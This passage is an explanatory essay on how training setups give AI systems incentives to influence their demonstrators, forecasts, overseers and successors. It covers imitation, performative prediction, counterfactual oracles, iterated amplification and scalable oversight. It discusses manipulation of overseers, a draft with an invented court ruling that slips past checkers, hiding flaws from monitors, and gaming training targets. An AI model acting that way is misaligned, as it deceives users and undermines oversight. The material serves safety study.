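Whether the demonstrator acts independently depends on how developers collect the data. Old letters cover only the situations the tenant got into. An assistant that makes a small mistake on Monday may face a situation on Tuesday that the tenant never met, with no example to follow. Developers can deal with this by letting the learner act and then asking the demonstrator what they would do in the situations it reached. This is interactive imitation, and it adds a path to the diagram:

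$$a_1 \to s_2 \to h_2 \to L_2.$$

The learner's first action $a_1$ leads to a new situation $s_2$, which affects the demonstrator's action $h_2$ and therefore the second loss. An action can now reduce the total loss by making the demonstrator easier to predict.

Suppose the assistant sends a letter on Monday, and on Tuesday the tenant says how they would answer the landlord's reply. The tenant would send a standard form on 10% of Mondays and an open letter on the rest. After an open letter, the landlord might bring up anything, and the tenant is equally likely to write any of eight answers. After a form, the landlord ticks a box and the tenant always answers in the same way. Even a perfect predictor has an average loss of $\log 8 = 2.08$ after an open letter, and it has no loss after a form. If the assistant sends the form with probability $q$, its total loss is

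$$-0.9\log(1-q) - 0.1\log q + 2.08\,(1-q).$$

| Assistant's chance of sending the form | Monday's loss | Tuesday's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, like the tenant | 0.33 | 1.87 | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.83 | 1.71 |

The total is lowest when $q$ is about 0.6. An assistant that minimises the total sends the form six times as often as the tenant would, because forms lead to situations where the tenant is predictable.

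Crediting each action only with its own loss removes this incentive, as it did for approval. Monday's loss alone is lowest at 10%. Ordinary supervised training does this automatically, because it treats the situations in its data as fixed and adjusts the learner only to match the demonstrator better in each one. The incentive returns if developers use reinforcement learning to minimise the total loss, or train several assistants and keep the one with the lowest total.

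One-step training doesn't remove the imitator's reason to influence the demonstrator if the demonstrator sees its output before acting. Suppose the assistant shows the tenant a draft, and developers treat the letter the tenant finally sends as the correct answer. If the draft is in the tenant's own style, the tenant feels free to improve it and sends it unchanged half the time. A draft in legal language looks too official to touch, so the tenant sends it unchanged 80% of the time. An assistant that maximises exact matches therefore writes in legal language. Its draft influences the tenant's letter, which affects the match, so the causal path is much like the one in approval training.

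### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster has the same kind of loss as an imitator, but it tries to match an event in the world. In the share-price example, traders read the forecast before they set the price. Everitt and colleagues draw this as an arrow from the system's answer to the state of the world and another from that state to the reward. Under the path criterion, the forecaster can therefore have an incentive to influence the share price.

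Economists and statisticians pay forecasters by proper scoring rules, which give the highest expected score to a forecaster who reports their true beliefs. The negative of the loss above is one such rule. The guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied what happens without that assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system publishes the probability $p$ of a bank run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

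$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

A forecast $p$ is accurate if it is a fixed point of $f$, meaning $f(p) = p$. Here 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate once published. Under the quadratic scoring rule, another proper rule, a forecast of $p$ scores $2p - p^2 - (1-p)^2$ if the run happens and $2(1-p) - p^2 - (1-p)^2$ if it doesn't.

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected score |
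|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The highest-scoring forecast is that a run is certain. This forecast is slightly inaccurate and nearly guarantees a run, although the system could have given an honest forecast that left the bank fairly safe. The system has no goal concerning the bank. It scores well because a near-certain event is easy to predict, just as the assistant gained by steering the tenant toward forms.

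A different scoring rule can't fully solve this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases with exactly one accurate forecast in which some other forecast scores higher. If an event has two outcomes and the designers know a limit on the forecast's influence, they can choose a rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as accurate as they like. But such a rule must penalise errors far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and it can still favour one accurate forecast over another. This partial solution fails with three or more outcomes. In the team's simulation of 948 random cases with five outcomes, using the quadratic rule, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, measured as the distance between the two lists of numbers. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a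 simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but in a more specific model that includes audits.

If a forecast of many Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, which then prevents the cases, there may be no accurate forecast to give. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) considers asking the forecaster to predict the number of cases with distancing and the number without it. Both predictions can be right whatever the government does. But they still influence which policy the government chooses, and only the prediction for that policy gets tested. The paper proves that, as a result, ordinary scoring rules can still reward inaccurate reports.

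One of their remedies is to score a forecast by an estimate of its divergence from the probabilities it brings about. In the formula for the imitator's loss, this keeps the term for the assistant's error and drops the term for the tenant's unpredictability. Making the world more predictable then doesn't in itself improve the score. All three accurate forecasts of the bank run would get the same perfect score, and the certain forecast would get a worse one.

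Training can have a similar effect if it holds the outcome fixed. Suppose developers publish a forecast $p$, observe how often runs follow, and retrain the system to report that frequency. The next forecast is $f(p)$, and training never rewards the system for changing the frequency. Oesterheld and colleagues show that procedures of this kind lead to accurate forecasts under suitable conditions, but don't select the accurate forecast that scores best. In the bank example, the result depends on the first forecast. A first forecast of 50% leads to 47.6% and eventually to 10%, while a first forecast of 70% leads to 71.8% and eventually to 90%. A high first forecast can therefore make a run likely even though the system has no incentive to cause one.

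The same goes for the assistant that shows the tenant its drafts. If training treats each final letter as a fixed answer to copy, it doesn't reward the assistant for discouraging edits. The assistant could still settle on legal language, because a tenant who doesn't dare change the drafts never gives it a different letter to learn from.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Developers can also remove the causal arrow from the answer to the outcome, as in the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded as if nobody had read its answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to train one. On a small, random share of occasions, called erasures, only a machine sees the system's answer, and it scores the answer once the outcome is known. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the reward is zero.

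| | Arrow from answer to outcome | Arrow from outcome to reward |
|---|---|---|
| People read the answer | Present | Absent, since the reward is always 0 |
| Nobody reads the answer | Absent | Present |

The full path from the answer through the outcome to the reward is therefore never present. Write $E$ for an erasure, $o$ for the answer, $F$ for the quantity in question and $S$ for a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is

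$$P(E)\;\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E].$$

The answer $o$ doesn't affect the chance of an erasure, and nobody reads it during an erasure, so it can't affect $F$ in that case. The best answer is therefore the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads the answer.

Everitt and colleagues draw the same idea as a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world that share background causes. In the actual copy, people read the forecast, and their reading it affects the share price. In the other copy, nobody reads it. The reward compares the forecast with the price in the second copy, so the forecast's effect on the actual price doesn't change the reward.

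Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the method with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. For a company that would earn 6, the network learns to forecast 6, and publication then raises the profit to $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$. Only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true after publication.

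Readers of a profit forecast would see it as a fault if publishing the forecast made it wrong, but for warnings this is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions they can then prevent from coming true. An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would have a reason to avoid such warnings.

The method only works for questions that a machine can check when nobody acts on the answer. To ask whether a medical treatment will work, people have to be willing to test the treatment during an erasure. They also can't respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. A commenter on *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* worries that this could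 happen by accident. If several groups build market forecasters and erase answers at different times, each system learns from prices that the others' published forecasts have affected. Another commenter objects that the scoring machine is a physical thing that a capable system might tamper with. The diagram omits this possibility by showing the reward as a simple comparison.

Christiano's essay *human in the counterfactual loop* proposes a similar scheme for supervising an agent's decisions. Before each decision that needs human judgement, the system flips a coin that comes up heads 0.001% of the time. On heads it asks a person, who may answer long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. In a million decisions it consults someone about ten times, so the person can spend days on each one. The system can't tell in advance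 which decisions the person will judge, so it can't behave well only on those.

Choosing decisions for review at random isn't enough to keep the person's judgement independent of the system. The person also has to judge without seeing the system's prediction, which could otherwise influence them. Even then, the many unreviewed decisions affect the world, including the person who reviews a later decision. The system could therefore still reduce its future loss by making that person more predictable, unless training scores each prediction only on its own loss.

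Christiano claimed that if such a system has a strong predictor, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from a mistake that would also have happened under real human oversight. He granted that the scheme doesn't stop a system that is motivated to remove human control. Like other forms of oversight, it relies on the system having no reason to do so.

### Planning ahead inside a language model

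Large language models first train by imitating the people who wrote their training text. The model predicts each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. The writers finished the text beforehand, so no prediction can affect them. A prediction also doesn't affect the model's next input, because in training the model continues from the writer's actual token, not its own guess. This separates the model from later labels more thoroughly than even interactive imitation with one-step credit does.

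A model can still prepare for later tokens internally. As it processes a text, it stores intermediate results at each position, and it can use them at every later position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show how training rewards this. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the model's parameters as used at position $i$. The parameters are the same at every position, so the gradient, which tells training how to adjust them, is

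$$\sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j.$$

The terms with $j = i$ improve the prediction at the current position, while those with $j > i$ improve later predictions by changing what the model computes now. The computation at position $i$ affects the prediction and loss at position $j$ through its stored result, not through the writer. Training therefore gives the model a reason to prepare for the writer's next words but no reason to change them.

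Wu and colleagues tested whether models do some computations only to help with later tokens (pre-caching) or just reuse what they needed anyway (breadcrumbs). They compared ordinary models with models trained without the $j > i$ terms. In one version of an artificial task that strongly favoured early preparation, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the other model's was 1.03, only a little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. On ordinary text, the difference was slight for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with losses of 3.28 and 3.40. A version that couldn't use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text came from breadcrumbs. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, though the largest they tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

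Later research has looked for plans inside trained models. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit", and Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of that word before the second line began. When they suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues found similar effects in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including versions without instruction training. When they changed one model's internal activity at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme, it replaced "Soaring above where true joy will sing" with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", changing the middle of the line as well as its last word.

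*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose "an" when it should, and suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom chose earlier words to suit it.

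Information about a later word can also be present in a model without affecting what it writes. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from several large models' internal state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time when the state was replaced at the most sensitive layer, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched. Those two relied on the last word of the first line throughout. How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that information about later tokens faded quickly in one artificial task but persisted in another that favoured working backwards from the end.

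These experiments cover plans only a few words long, in models much weaker than today's best. But they show that an imitator can choose early words to prepare for later ones, even though nothing in its training rewarded it for influencing anyone. People plan their sentences, and a model that represents the plan can predict the sentence better. Developers usually then train the same model with reinforcement learning. If that training rewards influence on users or raters, the model already has some ability to plan how to influence them.

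### When the learner cannot match the demonstrator

Christiano saw the appeal of a pure imitator, which he called a copycat. If it works, it "never does anything you wouldn't do", and it is easy to understand how that rules out most catastrophes. In *Against mimicry* he answered some common objections. A person isn't in the machine's position, but we can imagine the person operating the machine by remote control. The person may be bad at the task, but the machine can imitate a person who has AI help, as it does in amplification.

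He thought a different problem was serious. Suppose a robot is learning to stack blocks from a person who succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. If it is scored on how often it does the same thing as the person, it does best by failing every time, because failing matches the person 5% of the time and stacking slowly never does.

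Other measures of imitation don't solve the problem. The loss at the start of this section is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot gives zero probability to the quick success that the person usually achieves. Reversing the divergence penalises the robot for doing things the person never does. The loss is then $\log 20 = 3.0$ if the robot always fails, and infinite if it ever succeeds slowly. The person wants a slow, successful stack but never demonstrates one.

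The robot isn't influencing anyone here. In the diagram, it can control only how closely its action matches the demonstrator's, which is the wrong thing to optimise when their abilities differ. Christiano concluded that the sensible response is to go back to maximising an objective. The robot could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or a rater could score how well its action reproduces the intended behaviour. But a rater sees the action before scoring it, so the second option again lets the action affect the score through the overseer's beliefs.

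### Copying the demonstrator's aims

An imitator that matches its demonstrator well also copies what the demonstrator is trying to do. If the tenant writes letters to frighten landlords, the assistant will write frightening letters. It gains nothing from the landlord's fear, since its loss depends only on how closely its letters match the tenant's. If landlords stopped responding to threats, an agent rewarded for recovered money would stop making them, but the assistant would continue for as long as it predicted that the tenant would.

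The same applies to influence over the person it imitates. Suppose the tenant flatters everyone they write to, and the assistant learns from those letters. When the assistant later writes to the tenant, it may flatter them too, because it learned to write from flattering letters. No path in the diagram leads from the tenant's reaction to the loss, so developers can't prevent this by removing paths and would have to choose different demonstrations.

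How dangerous this could become depends partly on whether a very capable imitator would stay within the range of human behaviour. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction, including one by Christiano and two by Yudkowsky, and concludes that all six are flawed. That conclusion is only about extinction, and an imitator can still do a good deal of lesser harm by flattering and deceiving people as often as people do.

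## How does iterated amplification change the diagram?

An imitator usually can't do much more than the person it imitates. Iterated amplification is meant to get past this limit by having the model imitate the person working with copies of the model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed this for tasks that one person could neither perform nor judge, such as designing a city's transit system.

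In iterated amplification, a person $H$ answers questions with help from copies of the current model $X$. Given a question, $H$ thinks of a simpler question that would help and puts it to a copy of $X$. After seeing the answer, $H$ chooses the next subquestion, and repeats this a fixed number of times before combining the answers into an answer to the original question. Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for this combination of $H$ and several copies of $X$. Distillation trains $X$ to produce the combined answer directly. As $X$ improves, its copies give better subanswers, so the combined answer becomes a better training target for $X$.

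AlphaZero learns similarly, because its network is trained to match the result of a longer search. But AlphaZero searches for moves that win games, while amplification has no outside measure of success. Its goal is implicit in how $H$ splits questions and combines answers. To compare two transit designs, $H$ might ask copies of $X$ about cost, usefulness and risk, and then decide how much extra convenience is worth the extra money. $X$ has to learn that value judgement along with the facts.

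### One question, two rounds

One task in the 2018 experiments involves applying a fixed rule many times. Suppose there are eight people, and each always passes a parcel to the same neighbour:

$$1 \to 4 \to 7 \to 5 \to 2 \to 6 \to 8 \to 3 \to 1.$$

The question is who has the parcel four passes after person 1 has it. $H$ can look up any single pass and knows that four passes are two passes followed by two more.

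In the first round, $X$ answers at random. $H$ asks it who has the parcel two passes after person 1 and gets a useless reply, so the combined answer to the four-pass question is useless too. But $H$ can answer two-pass questions without $X$. Person 1 passes to 4 and 4 passes to 7, so the answer is 7. $X$ trains on $H$'s two-pass answers for every starting person.

In the second round, $H$ again asks who has the parcel two passes after person 1, and $X$ now answers 7. $H$ asks the same about person 7, and $X$ answers 2. $H$ reports that person 2 has the parcel after four passes, and $X$ trains to give that answer in one step. In the next round, $H$ can combine two of these four-pass answers to find who has the parcel after eight passes. The number of passes doubles each round, although $H$ never combines more than a few answers.

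This tree of questions only supplies the training data. The trained model $X$ doesn't have to work through it and may find a more direct method.

### What the 2018 experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues used five tasks of this kind. $X$ had to apply a permutation repeatedly (as in the parcel example), evaluate a chain of variable assignments, add up the values that matched a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find the label for the part of a network that contained a given point. The problems grew from size 8 to size 64 as $X$ improved.

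A hand-written algorithm replaced the person and split every question suitably. To call the algorithm less often, the researchers trained a second model, $H'$, to imitate it. Four processes ran at once. The first recorded how the algorithm split questions and combined answers, and the second trained $H'$ on those records. The third used $H'$ and copies of $X$ to answer new questions, and the fourth trained $X$ on the results.

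They compared this with ordinary supervised learning, in which $X$ trained on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, and needed about twice as much computation per question. But supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm, depending on the task. Teaching a system how to split problems can therefore require much less from an expert than supplying the solutions.

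The experiments also show that training can remain stable while the target moves. $X$ was always somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating, but it improved as that system did. However, the researchers chose problems that an algorithm could split into parts and whose answers they could check. They acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split real questions, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would split them.

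### Amplification with language models

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols, such as amplification, in production. However, researchers have used parts of amplification, and Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* presents the company's open models as an early application of it.

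*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a model that calls itself on parts of a long input. The researchers collected 2,250 runs from a model with 480 billion parameters and trained a model with 8 billion on a filtered set of them, which improved it substantially. The smaller model learned to make recursive calls, whereas iterated amplification would train it to answer without splitting the input. Amplification would also generate the training data with copies of the smaller model, not with a much larger one.

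In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), one model splits a problem and solves the parts, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the final answer matches a known solution. Amplification was meant to work without such an answer key. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) comes closer to that goal. Copies of a model discuss a problem, and training favours the reasoning behind the majority's answer. Single copies then became more accurate, with a gain of 21.5% on the mathematics test MathQA. But the copies' agreement replaces the person's judgement, so the training target includes no human values.

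Distillation works well in these systems. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a model generates several solutions, checks them and trains on the ones that pass. In most settings, the trained model does better with a single call than the original model does when it uses the same checks to answer.

The evidence on repeated rounds is mixed. *LoOPSD* (2026) makes a stronger teacher by running the current model's computation in a loop, then trains the ordinary model to match that teacher. After six rounds the model reached 50.9% accuracy, compared with 26.4% when its teacher was the same model without the loop. The improvement therefore depended on the teacher being better than the student. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) notes that repeatedly training a single model on the results of its own debates often leads to a plateau, and *ReSAIL* (2026) shows that repeated self-distillation doesn't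 guarantee continued improvement.

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) suggests one reason. A model trained on its own automatically checked programs got better at solving problems within a few attempts, but given enough attempts, the original model overtook it in every training run. Training had made good programs more common without extending what the model could eventually find. None of these systems has a person splitting the questions, so they test how amplification works more than how useful it is for oversight.

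### The diagram, node by node

Everitt and colleagues draw one round of iterated amplification, in which an earlier model $X_k$ helps produce the answers used to train a stronger model $X_{k+1}$. Suppose the tenant asks what to write to the landlord.

| Node | What it stands for | In the tenant's case |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | The original question | What should the letter say? |
| $Q_i$ | Simpler questions | Is there a legal deadline? What evidence is there? |
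| $A_i$ | The answers $X_k$ gives to them | "The deadline is 30 June" |
| $\hat A$ | The user's combined answer, which is the distillation target | The letter the tenant puts together |
| $A$ | The answer $X_{k+1}$ gives, the only decision node | The letter the new model writes |
| $R$ | The reward, a utility node | How closely the two letters match |

Two routes lead from the question to the reward:

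$$Q \to Q_i \to A_i \to \hat A \to R \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \dashrightarrow A \to R.$$

The dashed arrow is an information link. The learner's answer $A$ has an arrow only to $R$, so this is the supervised learning diagram with a more elaborate way of producing the label. By the path criterion, $X_{k+1}$ has no incentive to control the subquestions, the subanswers or the target.

The reward measures agreement with $\hat A$, whether or not $\hat A$ is true. If $X_k$ incorrectly answers that there is no deadline, the tenant leaves the deadline out of the letter, and $X_{k+1}$ then loses reward for mentioning it. The missing path prevents the learner from influencing the target, but the earlier model's mistakes can still affect it.

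Although $X_k$ also chooses answers, Everitt and colleagues don't give it a decision node. They considered adding one but found that it complicated the diagram without adding much insight, and they regard running the earlier model as an implementation detail of how the training data are produced. This is reasonable if we want to know what $X_{k+1}$ can gain, because $X_k$ no longer changes during the round and works like any other tool the tenant might use. But the criterion applies only to paths that begin at a decision, so we can't use this version of the diagram to determine what $X_k$ might gain.

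### Drawing the earlier model as an agent

Let us give $X_k$ a decision node for each subanswer and a utility node $R_k$ for the reward in its own training. The new model's reward becomes $R_{k+1}$. Since the tenant chooses each subquestion after seeing the previous answers, the first subanswer can affect the target in two ways:

$$A_1 \to \hat A \to R_{k+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to Q_2 \to A_2 \to \hat A \to R_{k+1}.$$

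The existing arrows now form paths that start from a decision. An answer about the deadline can change the tenant's letter directly or lead the tenant to ask something different next. Either way, it changes what the new model will learn.

These paths end at the new model's reward. If $X_k$ is trained only to match its own targets, $R_k$ doesn't depend on what happens to its successor, so $X_k$ can influence $R_{k+1}$ but has no incentive to. The separation is less clear in the 2018 experiments, where a single $X$ was trained continuously and an average of its recent versions answered the subquestions. If training credited $X$ with its reward in later rounds, the paths would lead back to its own utility, and it could gain by shaping its future targets.

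A path can also lead back to the earlier model within a single round if its reward depends on the final result. In the divide-and-conquer system, the path runs from the model's work on the parts through the final answer to its reward. A fixed answer key determines that reward, so the model is rewarded for helping to produce a correct answer. If a person judged the final answer instead, the path would pass through the person's beliefs.

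Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a scheme that creates such a path on purpose. As well as imitating the amplified system, the model trains to increase the reward that a person earns in some environment while consulting it:

$$A_i \to \text{person's beliefs} \to \text{person's action} \to R_k.$$

This could teach the model to explain clearly, since a confused person will act badly. Hubinger warns that it could also encourage the model to trick the person, because training now rewards answers for changing what the person does.

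### Three ways to distil

The 2018 experiments trained $X$ to reproduce the amplified system's answer. Hubinger compares this with training a model to earn the amplified system's approval, and with using the amplified system's feedback to train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

With imitation, the person and the copies write their answer without seeing the learner's, so there is no path from the learner to its target. In the limit of perfect training, the model would behave like a huge tree of people, each of whom can put questions to others below them. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A real model would need unlimited data, size and training time to match it exactly. Humans would make every decision in the tree, though they could still make mistakes or act on bad motives.

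Approval changes where the copies sit in the diagram. The learner first proposes an answer, and the person then questions the copies about it before giving a rating:

$$A \to \text{copies' answers about } A \to \text{overseer's judgement} \to R.$$

A second path goes directly from $A$ to the overseer's judgement, since the person also reads the answer. Under imitation, the copies helped produce a target that the learner could not affect. Now their advice depends on what the learner writes, so the learner can gain by influencing them as well as the person. The limiting tree is also harder to understand because it contains models at every level, each trained to win the approval of a person who consults another such model.

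Approval has advantages that might make developers accept this risk. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, so an approval-trained model can earn reward for an idea that no person in the tree would have had. Approval also avoids the problem of the slow block-stacking robot, which a rater could reward for a success that the demonstrator never showed it. But Hubinger points out that a convincing bad idea can also earn approval, and if the idea's faults take a long time to appear, the method may look better than it is.

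One variant recovers the HCH limit. The person decides what they would have answered before seeing the model's answer, and then rates how close the two are, so the model cannot influence the person's answer. The model could still gain if the person misjudged the comparison, for example because a fluent paraphrase hid a difference in meaning. An automatic measure of distance would remove the person's judgment from the comparison, but it might be poor at detecting whether two letters mean the same thing.

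Recursive reward modelling uses reinforcement learning over many steps. The amplified overseer gives feedback on the learner's behaviour, a reward model learns from the feedback, and the learner maximises its total reward over a whole task. This restores paths such as

$$a_1 \to s_1 \to s_2 \to r_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_1 \to s_1 \to \text{later feedback} \to r_3.$$

The learner can therefore gain by preparing a later trick or by changing the feedback that trains its reward model. But it can also discover long strategies that short-term approval wouldn't reward. Hubinger adds that the models in the tree might compete for control of its final output if they value that output differently.

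| Scheme | Paths from the learner's action to its reward | What it may have an incentive to influence |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the amplified answer, scored automatically | $A \to R$ | Only how closely the answers match |
| Comparison by a person with an answer settled beforehand | $A \to$ person's comparison $\to R$ | How similar the answers seem |
| One-step approval from the amplified overseer | $A \to$ overseer's judgement $\to R$, and $A \to$ copies' answers $\to$ overseer's judgement $\to R$ | The overseer's beliefs and wishes, and the copies' advice |
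| Reinforcement learning over many steps | The approval paths, and paths through later states, actions and feedback | All of these, and later states and feedback |

The first row assumes that the person and the copies know nothing about the learner's answer while they work, unlike the tenant who edited the assistant's drafts.

### A stronger overseer on the same path

The draft letter with the invented court ruling averages $9 - 7q$, where $q$ is the chance that the tenant's helper catches the invention. The honest draft gets 7, so the letter with the invented ruling has the higher average when $q$ is below about 29%.

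Amplification lets the tenant consult several copies. Suppose each copy has a 25% chance of noticing the invented ruling. If the copies' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ copies notices it is $1 - 0.75^n$.

| Copies consulted | Chance of catching the invention | Dishonest draft's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7.25 |
| 2 | 44% | 5.94 |
| 4 | 68% | 4.21 |

A second copy is enough to make honesty the better strategy, but copies of one model tend to miss the same errors. If all four always miss the same fabrications, the chance of detection stays at 25% and dishonesty remains the better strategy. The tenant would do better to give the copies different tasks, perhaps asking one whether the court exists and another whether the letter describes the quoted law correctly.

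A stronger overseer changes which drafts score well, but the path through the tenant's opinion remains, as it does with a single helper. The learner still gains by finding a wording that all the copies miss. Hubinger expects this incentive could make a model more likely to hide facts from the overseer or disguise its internal workings. However, a model trained for approval might also give more helpful information, which would make it a better assistant for the overseer in the next round.

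Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes ideal oversight as being as good as that of a person who understood all the reasons behind an output and could reflect on it without limit. Such an overseer would recognise the invented ruling every time. The learner's only way to raise its mark would still be to affect the overseer's judgement, but inventing evidence would no longer work.

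### What keeps the overseer ahead?

Amplification depends on the assumption that a person coordinating several copies of $X$ can do better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the team doesn't have to be efficient, since ten copies that together do only 10% better than one still provide a useful target. The copies can work one after another, and they have no office politics. Human organisations outperform individuals despite such problems, which the researchers take as support for the assumption.

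Problems that require a flash of insight may be harder to divide, and Hubinger notes that imitative amplification will fall short on them if trees of people can't reproduce such insights. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) argues that human splitting doesn't scale well to complex tasks, and proposes training an AI system to split them into parts a human-level system can judge. In the diagram, the choice of subquestions would then be another trained decision with a path to the final answer. A splitter rewarded for approval could gain by leaving out a question that would expose a flaw.

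Errors must also stay small as the questions get harder. Suppose $X$ answers two-pass questions about the parcel correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, and copies every later target perfectly. A four-pass answer needs two correct subanswers, so it is correct about 98% of the time ($0.99^2$). A 64-pass answer depends on 32 two-pass answers, so it is correct only about 72% of the time ($0.99^{32}$). The 2018 experiments largely avoided this problem because the scripted $H$ could answer the simplest questions perfectly without help. $X$ learned those answers almost without error, which gave the next level a reliable base that is missing when $H$ is a person judging evidence or weighing values.

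With imitation, the amplified system sets the learner's target, so the learner will usually remain a little behind. Hubinger notes that the learner could still overtake the target by finding a more compact way to do what the whole team was doing. Approval sets no comparable limit, since a learner can earn high ratings for work that the overseer could not have produced. Even an overseer who is stronger overall might fail to detect deception, because hiding a flaw may be easier than finding it.

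*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how well a chain of overseers would do in four games. Each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then oversees the next. The gap in general ability was 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would score about 91% of the points on average. The estimated success rate for oversight was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% when the overseer had to find a hidden flaw in code, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower still for stronger systems. In these games the stronger model competes against its overseer, so the results are a better guide to approval training than to imitation.

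People also have to use the help well. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes mixed results from earlier work. CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' answers, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistance on 3,957 questions relevant to oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. In one condition, Google's Gemini split each question into parts, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater. This reverses the 2018 procedure, in which the person splits the question.

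The majority answer from three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. Gemini alone was right about 63% of the time, so the combination was only slightly better than the model. The average also hides a change that matters more for oversight:

| | Raters alone | Raters with Gemini's help |
|---|---|---|
| Right when Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Spotted unsafe plans | 89.7% | 84.9% |

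The raters' accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on questions that Gemini had answered correctly. They moved toward Gemini's answers, whether they were right or wrong. On one of the eight sets of questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the assistance caused the difference.

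Their data also show that a better combination is possible. Unassisted raters were right on 13.2% of all questions where Gemini was wrong, so choosing perfectly between the two would have reached 76.6%. None of the selection methods they tested consistently came close. Across 260 configurations, even the best method for each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone.

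## Can a model gain by shaping what its successor learns?

In amplification, each model's sub-answers help set the target that its successor learns from:

$$A_i \to \hat A \to \text{what the successor learns}.$$

A model trained only to match its own targets has no incentive to use this influence. But developers can create one unintentionally, for example by using the result to train the network that supplies the sub-answers, or by choosing between models based on how later rounds turn out.

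### Empty answers that make the target easy

The 2018 experiments used a single network in this way. Suppose that before writing to the landlord, the tenant asks such a network whether there is a legal deadline. If it answers "30 June", the tenant might write any of several reasonable letters, so even a perfect predictor of the tenant has an expected loss of 0.2. If it answers "it depends", the tenant gives up and always writes the same short note, which the network predicts with a loss of 0.

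The network also trains on "Is there a legal deadline?" as a question in its own right, so an empty answer to it increases the network's loss. Suppose the increase is 0.1.

| Answer about the deadline | Loss on that question | Loss on the letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
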